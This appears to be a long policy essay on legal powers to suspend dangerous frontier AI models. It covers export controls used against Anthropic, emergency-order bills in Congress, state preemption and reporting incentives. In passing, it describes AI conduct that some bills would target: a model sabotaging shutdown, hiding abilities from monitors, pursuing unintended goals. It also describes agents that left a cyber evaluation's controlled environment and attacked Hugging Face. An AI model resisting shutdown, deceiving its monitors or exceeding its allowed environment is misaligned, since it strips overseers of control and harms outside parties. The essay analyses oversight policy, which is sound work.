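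Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The rule covers source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but not object code, the version a computer runs. This exclusion applies even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. The government would probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The essay calls this argument weak because the law has not treated the mere possibility of extracting something as a release of it.

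*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority more plausible. A model's answer might be "technology" if it contained the information someone needs to build or use a controlled hacking tool. That theory would support blocking those answers. It is harder to justify a ban on every answer that way, including help with a cover letter, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters don't work.

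No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. (The law firm Spencer Fane represented Legion.)

Officials face few legal requirements when they send such a letter. Kessler told the House that the letters don't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications go through. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a judge whether an agency acted arbitrarily. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has trouble getting a judge to examine the evidence.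 The 2018 Act also sets no expiry date for a letter and gives no one the right to a prompt hearing.

On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick a letter with a dozen questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies.

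### An order aimed at people

Export controls regulate who receives something, so they are poorly suited to most of the dangers of a frontier model. Suppose Commerce had sent the same letter to Larkfield over its pathogen result. If Larkfield already checked its users' passports, it could keep serving every American, including one who wanted to start an epidemic, while a vaccine researcher in Toronto would lose access. Larkfield's American staff could continue using the model internally and training its successor, and the letter wouldn't require anyone to improve the filter.

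Foreign staff would have to stop, and they might be best able to repair the fault, as Rozenshtein pointed out about Anthropic. Export rules also generally exclude software that its owner has published. Larkfield could therefore argue that publishing its weights had taken the model outside the controls, although publishing them would be the most dangerous thing it could do.

So the worldwide shutdown in June depended on Anthropic being unable to tell its foreign users from its American ones. Other companies may be able to do so next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find out which of their foreign users could reach the models, directly or through other software. A developer with reliable nationality checks could obey a similar letter without interrupting service for Americans.

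On June 26 Lutnick first relaxed the order, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the aim is to control who has access, since officials could name the users of Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

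### The terms on which it ended

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and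 share its reports on attackers with them before publication.

Under a reporting law, a company reports first, and its report may lead to an order. In this case the order came first, and Anthropic promised to report to get it lifted. Some of its promises go further than SB 53, because they cover jailbreaks that have hurt nobody and give officials access before a release. If Anthropic breaks them, it could lose its best products, which would hurt it far more than a fine under SB 53.

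The promises bind only one company, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that their exact terms are secret. The public doesn't know what counts as malicious activity or how soon Anthropic must report it. The government could restore the controls without notice, a hearing or an appeal. Some of the cooperation also predates the order, since Anthropic had already been giving government testers access to its models for nearly two years.

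### Other powers the government could borrow

Export controls are one of several existing American powers that officials might try to use against an unsafe model, though none was written for that purpose.

The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information, as the Biden administration did from AI developers. It also lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Officials could probably make Larkfield serve the Pentagon first. They would struggle to use the Act to stop Larkfield from serving anyone at all, because Congress designed it to deal with shortages and limited the president's power to control the civilian market. They might slow Larkfield's next training run by directing scarce chips to defense work, but a judge could easily see that as a pretext.

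**Emergency economic powers** come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses the Act to forbid some cloud services to Russia, so it fits remote access to a model better than export law does. But the Act doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that a model and its answers are such materials. The Act is also of little use when an American company serves Americans. Rasser adds that the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and that courts may likewise require clear permission from Congress before the president regulates AI this way.

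A related order from 2019 lets the Commerce Department restrict technology that foreign adversaries supply to the US. It could be useful against a Chinese model, but not against Larkfield's.

The **Federal Trade Commission** can order companies to file reports and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. If Larkfield falsely advertised that its filters blocked all help with pathogens, the commission could ask a court to stop the claim, and perhaps the sales that depended on it. If Larkfield's advertising were truthful, the commission would have a harder case. It would have to show that a practice caused consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh, and most of the people a pathogen would kill aren't Larkfield's customers.

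On September 30, 2026, a commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. Such an investigation can collect extensive information, but it can restrict a model only through a settlement or a court order.

Under **procurement and supply-chain rules**, the government acts as a customer and can refuse to buy a model, or buy only from companies that pass a safety test. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. The label could cost a developer a lot of money, but it didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Fable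 5 to the public a few months later. The dispute behind the label also didn't involve a dangerous fault in a model.

A **court injunction** can stop almost any activity, including training and internal use, if that activity breaks an existing law. In 1979 the government got a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such injunctions, but no comparable law exists for AI models. If Larkfield's agents broke into another company, the victim could seek an injunction under the federal computer-crime law. But that law covers intentional access, and Larkfield would say that it didn't intend the break-in.

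| Power | Make the developer report? | Stop sales to Americans? | Stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes, for instance as a condition of a license | Not directly | Only by foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about foreign dealings | No | Only where a foreigner has an interest |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | With a court order, if the sales are unfair or deceptive | Unlikely |
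| Procurement rules | Only if it wants government contracts | Only sales to agencies and their contractors | No |
| Court injunction | During the lawsuit | If the sales break a law | If the use breaks a law |

### Whether the power already exists

One could conclude from the June episode that the government needs no new law, because it has already stopped a frontier model without one. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI restricted its next release at the government's request. Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days before the letter, yet Anthropic ended up needing a license. Officials also went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in nine hours, a speed few regulators could match.

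Anthropic's compliance shows that the government can get a large American company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not that the government had the legal power to require it. Anthropic had good reasons to comply before disputing the order. Deliberately breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the company was preparing to go public. A developer with less to lose might go to court and win. Officials would then discover during an emergency that they had no power to act, which should worry people who want strong intervention at least as much as people who don't.

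The case for a statute is therefore stronger. Rozenshtein, who thought the order might be lawful, still wanted Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pressing for a fixed procedure to replace case-by-case reviews.

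The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, made the most specific proposals for preventing a repeat. It proposed that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria would specify which capabilities trigger a review, when a fixable fault becomes an emergency, what notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The export bureau could restrict a model only after CAISI had evaluated it and issued a written finding. Before suspending public access, the government would have to find in writing that the model was causing broad and ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the suspension order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal.

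Most of this would have helped in June. Anthropic would have known what to fix, and customers such as Legion would have known when the order would end. But "ongoing harm" is too demanding a test for an emergency. If a jailbreak let anyone get pathogen instructions from Larkfield's model, officials would have to wait until somebody had used them. Likely and severe harm should be enough to justify a short suspension. Requiring a CAISI finding could also cause delay, since Rasser puts the center's staff at roughly 30.

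Rasser's own plan better addresses the need for speed. A new agency, with CAISI as its technical base, would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against results it already held from pre-release testing. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a full written determination within 30 days. The response would depend on the danger, ranging from a repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. If Anthropic's account is right, the June jailbreak would have led only to a repair.

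Somebody would still have to decide what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. This is a sensible start for published criteria, although companies that sell models shouldn't make the final decision on them. Because the scale compares each model with existing tools, a dangerous ability that one company has already released would add nothing new in the next model, so the acceptable level of danger could rise with every release.

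Published criteria would do little good if officials could ignore them and send another export-control letter. Congress would have to say whether a new power replaces those borrowed from other laws. An exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act is meant to settle this.

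## Bills in the US Congress that join reporting to emergency orders

On July 23, 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous frontier model without relying on export law. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Both bills would also require developers to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let officials act before anyone was hurt, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to wait until a model had misbehaved.

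### How a warning would reach the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act divides frontier developers into ordinary, "large" and "very large" groups. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spends at least $10 billion on AI development. Each group has all the duties of the smaller ones, plus some of its own.

The House bill also divides the work between two officials. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive reports, write detailed rules and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private assessors that very large developers would have to hire. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, so a warning would have to reach the Secretary before it could lead to an order restricting a model.

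| Information | Developers covered | Who gets it, and when | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Under Secretary, within 72 hours | Review it |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large and very large | Under Secretary, normally every three months | Review it |
| Regular IVO assessment | Very large | Under Secretary, at least every six months | Nothing specified |
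| IVO report that an earlier finding no longer holds | Very large | Under Secretary, within seven days | Nothing specified |
| IVO referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | Very large | Secretary, within 72 hours | Consider an emergency order |

Suppose a model belonging to Larkfield, the invented developer, breaks into another company. The Under Secretary would have to review Larkfield's incident report, but the bill sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the Under Secretary to tell the Secretary about the report. An Under Secretary who read about a serious attack would almost certainly pass it on. The lack of a requirement matters more for a report that looks minor, such as one about a model that hid a few of its actions from monitoring, because someone has to recognize its importance before passing it on. Still, requiring a review improves on California's SB 53, which lets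 officials leave the quarterly summaries unread.

An IVO's referral would go straight to the Secretary, so it could report Larkfield's one-in-twenty pathogen result in November, weeks before the company had to publish anything. But Larkfield has to give the IVO records only "upon request". The IVO would see the result in time if it asked for new test results every week, but might not if it asked every quarter.

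Larkfield would choose its own IVO, and presumably pay it, which gives the IVO a reason not to raise the alarm. The bill counters this by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. An IVO can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing its license is the main risk a careless IVO would face.

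The test for a referral is oddly different from the test for an order. An IVO must refer a model only if its protections fall below an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as enough for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary doesn't have to consider benefits when issuing an order. An IVO might therefore not refer a very useful but very dangerous model that the Secretary could legally suspend.

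Even a referral doesn't oblige the Secretary to do anything. The bill sets no deadline for a response and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act.

### The finding and the reach of an order

To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As in SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading someone's control.

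This may be easier to prove than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, Larkfield's model would pose such a risk from the day of its release, even if nobody used it in an attack for a year. However, a judge might well read "imminent" more strictly.

The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models, so Larkfield probably couldn't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same pathogen advice.

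An order could stop all or part of a model's training, release or internal use. For instance, the Secretary could forbid Larkfield to use the model to answer biology questions, or allow Larkfield to offer it to everyone as long as a particular filter was running. The order would also cover versions that Larkfield made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so Larkfield couldn't get around the order by training a copy.

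The order would also bind Larkfield's affiliates and anyone who knew of it and acted together with the company, such as a cloud host, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working independently of the company.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from a developer's "storage" of a model, but the Secretary's power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. If Larkfield stopped using its model and left the weights on a poorly guarded server, the Secretary would have no clear power to make Larkfield secure them. The bill also gives no one the power to make a developer preserve its logs once an investigation starts.

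### From the first order to a judge

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Larkfield would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided in writing that there was no time. The order would have to describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions, the conditions for ending them, and any correction that would remove the danger. Anthropic received much less than this in the June export-control letter.

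Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on November 23. The process could then run as follows:

- **December 3:** last day for Larkfield to ask for a hearing.
- **January 2:** if Larkfield asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by now.
- **January 7:** the provisional order expires, 45 days after service.
- **April 6:** if the Secretary issues a final order on January 6, it expires now, after 90 days.

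The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on the current facts. Larkfield could apply to have the restrictions lifted earlier and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to lift the restrictions if the stated conditions were met or the danger had passed.

Without a renewal, the two orders could last about four and a half months, close to the four months by which open models trailed closed ones in the spring. The time limits therefore suit a model that is dangerous because of what it helps people do, while renewals make more sense for one that is dangerous because of how it behaves.

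At the hearing, the Secretary must show Larkfield all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal purchasing rules, which use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read it the same way here, a test result indicating a 25% chance of serious danger might be enough, though it would fail the ordinary civil standard.

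The weak point is independence, because the Secretary either decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a judge might never examine the evidence. Larkfield earns $5 million a day, so a 45-day suspension could cost it $225 million in revenue. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, because a second provisional order needs materially different ones. Even so, letting a judge review the order after two weeks would protect developers better without preventing a quick suspension.

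After a final order, Larkfield can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The suspension continues unless the court pauses it. The judge would decide whether the order was "arbitrary", "capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, courts usually defer to an agency's technical judgment if the agency has explained its reasoning.

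The Secretary would also have to include a technical assessment with the finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could make the finding without an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods within a year.

Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. That maximum is twice Larkfield's daily earnings, but if officials would detect secret internal use only one time in four, the expected penalty is at most $2.5 million. The threat of prison probably matters more, since a person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could face up to ten years.

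The public would see less of this process than Congress would. Congressional committees would receive every order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift restrictions.

### One federal route

The bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Another law could authorize such an order only if it expressly referred to Section 8.

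This would only partly prevent a repeat of the June order. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models. The government could argue that this was a different reason from catastrophic risk and that export controls still applied. A company could reply that the clause also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a judge could consider more than the stated reason.

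The bill would leave smaller dangers under the old rules. If a jailbreak could cause $200 million in damage, well below the bill's $1 billion threshold, Commerce could still try to use an export-control letter, with no hearing and no expiry date. A developer would then have more protection against an order based on a catastrophic danger than against one based on a moderate danger. Congress could avoid this by extending the exclusivity clause to every order based on a model's safety and adding milder powers for smaller dangers.

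### Four criticisms of the text

The FRONTIER Act contains no subpoena power, as its critics point out, and doesn't let the Under Secretary compel testimony or demand documents in general. But very large developers and their IVOs must give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident, and can issue regulations requiring more detail in every incident report.

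For the largest companies, these powers could produce much of what a subpoena would. But the list of violations that carry a fine leaves out the duty to hand over unredacted material. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the list includes a subsection on state attorneys general that puts no duty on developers. The Attorney General could still ask a court to make the company comply.

**Only the largest developers have IVOs**, so only they have an outsider with a duty to warn the Secretary. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion of its investors' money and earned $4 billion would have no IVO, and the Under Secretary couldn't order an extra assessment of it. The Secretary could still suspend its model, because emergency orders can apply to every frontier developer, but would be less likely to learn in time that the model was dangerous. This is the most serious of the four criticisms.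 Letting the Under Secretary order an assessment of any frontier developer after an incident would largely answer it.

The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, although the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set them so that they cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in efficiency. Meeting those requirements would sometimes mean lowering a threshold. The Secretary would generally have no authority under the bill over a dangerous model trained with slightly under 10^26 operations. Officials could still try export controls or another borrowed power, since the exclusivity clause covers only frontier models.

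Finally, the July bill contains **no appropriation**. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the registry. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another, so it could still provide the money separately. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would need technical staff to challenge an IVO's conclusions.

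Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations. An employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel for members of the public, but that channel doesn't cover other breaches of the law, and the bill doesn't protect the employee from being fired.

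### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or returning customers to an older version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in their 2023 paper.

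Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower. Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that one of these had already happened:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
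- The model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursued a goal its developer or operator hadn't intended.

Larkfield's pathogen result isn't on this list, so Homeland Security couldn't stop the December release. It might be able to act after an attack by arguing that Larkfield never intended its model to help, but only if the attack had killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. If a model deceives its monitors, however, the bill requires no injury or damage.

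These events don't count if they happen during red-teaming or "other structured testing". That could exclude the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Homeland Security could argue that the attack counts because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left it. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Excluding tests makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behavior in a laboratory, but the exclusion should end when the model affects anyone outside.

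Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors released the bill days after news of the hack. The hack explains the attention the bill got, but it probably didn't influence the wording, because the text is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

The revenue test could also exclude new models, because a company must have earned $500 million from the covered technology in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield's December model counts as a new technology, it will have had less than a month of sales by January, and the bill might not apply to it until 2028. Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule each year, so it could close this gap if it noticed the problem in time.

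In some ways this bill is stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Homeland Security could issue subpoenas, and a company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records. The department would then have to verify the company's compliance through an inspection or similar review.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
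| What the official must find | An imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has happened |
| Can it stop a model with no outside users? | Yes | Generally no |
| Subpoenas | No | Yes |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit stated |
| Internal review | Hearing and decision within 30 days of the request | Decision within five days; silence means refusal |
| First review by a court | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days of the order |
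| Highest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

Congress could combine the best features of the two bills, taking the finding and time limits from the FRONTIER Act and the subpoenas, preservation duty and earlier access to a court from the AI Kill Switch Act. But the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to Section 8, so if Congress passed both bills as written, a company facing a Homeland Security order could argue that the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause made the order unenforceable.

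The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as its title indicates, starts from a prohibition. Under a law of this kind, officials wouldn't need to find that a particular model was dangerous. They would use reports to learn whether a developer was close to violating the ban or had already violated it. This avoids the risk that an official will wait too long to act, but it requires a definition of superintelligence that officials can apply before training ends, and compute thresholds show how hard such a definition is to write.

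### What happens to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would create federal powers and also override, or preempt, state laws. As introduced in July, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

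The word "new" alone could lead to a lawsuit. SB 53 is already in force, so California could argue that the law's obligations aren't new, despite what the sponsors intended.

On its face, the July bill would stop California from requiring a safety report but might leave it free to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Such a ban was the core of California's vetoed SB 1047. The three areas all concern information, and nothing in the clause clearly stops a state from banning a release. The exclusivity clause wouldn't stop a state either, because it binds only federal officials. A company could still argue that a ban conflicted with the federal system, and might win.

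Federal transparency duties might also face the free-speech challenges that threaten the state laws. The bill has no severability clause to govern what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually keep the rest of a law when they can, so they might strike down the federal reporting duties but keep the ban on state ones, in which case nobody would have to report.

At a panel on December 1, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That limit comes from the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to the July bill, which has no end date.

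Fiefia has a direct interest in the question because his own bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). At the panel, he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of issues such as fraud and children's safety. This division is fairly close to the one in the July bill, although he opposes broad preemption.

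Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued on the same panel for one national standard. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few frontier developers.

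Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. He thought ordinary legal rules could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

### Trahan's revision

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that moves toward Butler's position. What it calls "floor preemption" would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models largely without people, and submit that work to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

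Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November. Press accounts of the outline focus on state law and reporting, so it is unclear whether she would change the emergency orders.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes that under a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and the July bill gives them 72 hours, so the bill's deadline would presumably replace California's. Illinois and the July bill both require a yearly audit but differ in the details. If a court compared whole laws, one strong provision could keep several weak ones in force. Comparing them duty by duty would be more faithful to the idea of a floor, though companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

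Industry would get less from the new version. The July bill would have subjected companies to an emergency power and tougher audits, but it would also have given them a single set of reporting rules. The new version sets only a floor, so New York could still add its own requirements, and companies have less reason to support the bill. The change should please some of the bill's critics. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, among the critics of preemption in the June draft. The group later supported the July bill even without a floor, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases.

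### Prospects in the next Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Very little time remains, because any bill that hasn't passed by early January expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

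They will do so under Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans there.

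President Trump could also veto it. His administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor wouldn't provide, and the exclusivity clause would take away some of the freedom the administration used against Anthropic. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

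Democrats are divided on how to proceed. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said in June that the discussion draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. A new panel could bring the two bills together. Without one, the FRONTIER Act would probably return to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while the AI Kill Switch Act, which amends homeland security law, could go to a different committee.

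Disclosure and outside audits have the widest support. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the September conference that large developers and safety advocates both back them, and that Congress could act on them quickly. Congress could therefore pass the reporting duties first and leave the emergency orders for later, which would create a federal system much like California's current one.

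## Whether the threat of intervention makes developers report less

A developer that expects to lose a product because of a report has a reason to report less, so officials with the power to stop a model might hear about fewer dangers than officials without it. Some people think this is a good reason for Congress to pass the reporting duties first and leave the emergency orders for later. The usual reply is that knowing more is of limited use to officials who can't act.

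### Looking less, writing less and defining the event away

A developer can keep a danger out of its reports without lying. Larkfield, the invented developer whose model helps a novice with a pathogen in one attempt in twenty, could skip the test that would reveal this. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously. The FRONTIER Act has this weakness, because its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer "learns facts" that support a reasonable belief in an incident, and a company that keeps poor logs of what its agents do may never learn those facts.

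Larkfield could also run the test and write as little as possible about it. In October 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Unisys, an IT company, $4 million for describing cyberattacks to investors as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had already broken into its systems twice.

A company can also avoid reporting an incident by calling it something else. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, paid the hackers $100,000 through a program that rewards researchers for finding security flaws, and had them sign agreements containing the false claim that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the commission.

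AI laws leave room for this too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that whether a developer must report an event that hasn't hurt anyone yet depends on the wording of the deception clause in California's SB 53. The clause excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI systems that misbehaved on their own, concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside the law's definition, though it leaves the legal question to a separate analysis.

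Criminologists call the crimes that never reach police statistics the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI incidents. As a remedy, it proposes counting both the attempts that safeguards contained and those they did not.

### When it pays to report

Suppose Larkfield has found a fault and cares only about money. It should report if:

(chance that a report leads to suspension) × (cost of suspension) < (chance of being found out) × (penalty + cost of suspension)

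The following figures are illustrative. A suspension costs Larkfield $500 million, and it has a 20% chance of being found out if it says nothing. The penalty is $30 million, which is what 30 days of silence could cost under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day. The expected cost of hiding the fault is:

0.20 × ($30 million + $500 million) = $106 million

If one report in ten leads to a suspension, reporting has an expected cost of $50 million (0.10 × $500 million), and Larkfield reports. If three in ten do, the expected cost is $150 million, and Larkfield doesn't report. The break-even point is a 21.2% chance of suspension, so on these figures a government can suspend about one in five reported models without deterring developers from reporting.

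The penalty accounts for only $6 million of the $106 million. Almost all the rest comes from the assumption that officials who uncover a hidden fault will certainly suspend the model. If a hidden fault carried the same 10% chance of suspension as a reported one, hiding it would cost 0.20 × ($30 million + $50 million) = $16 million, and Larkfield would hide it. To get Larkfield to report, officials therefore have to treat a hidden fault much more harshly than a reported one.

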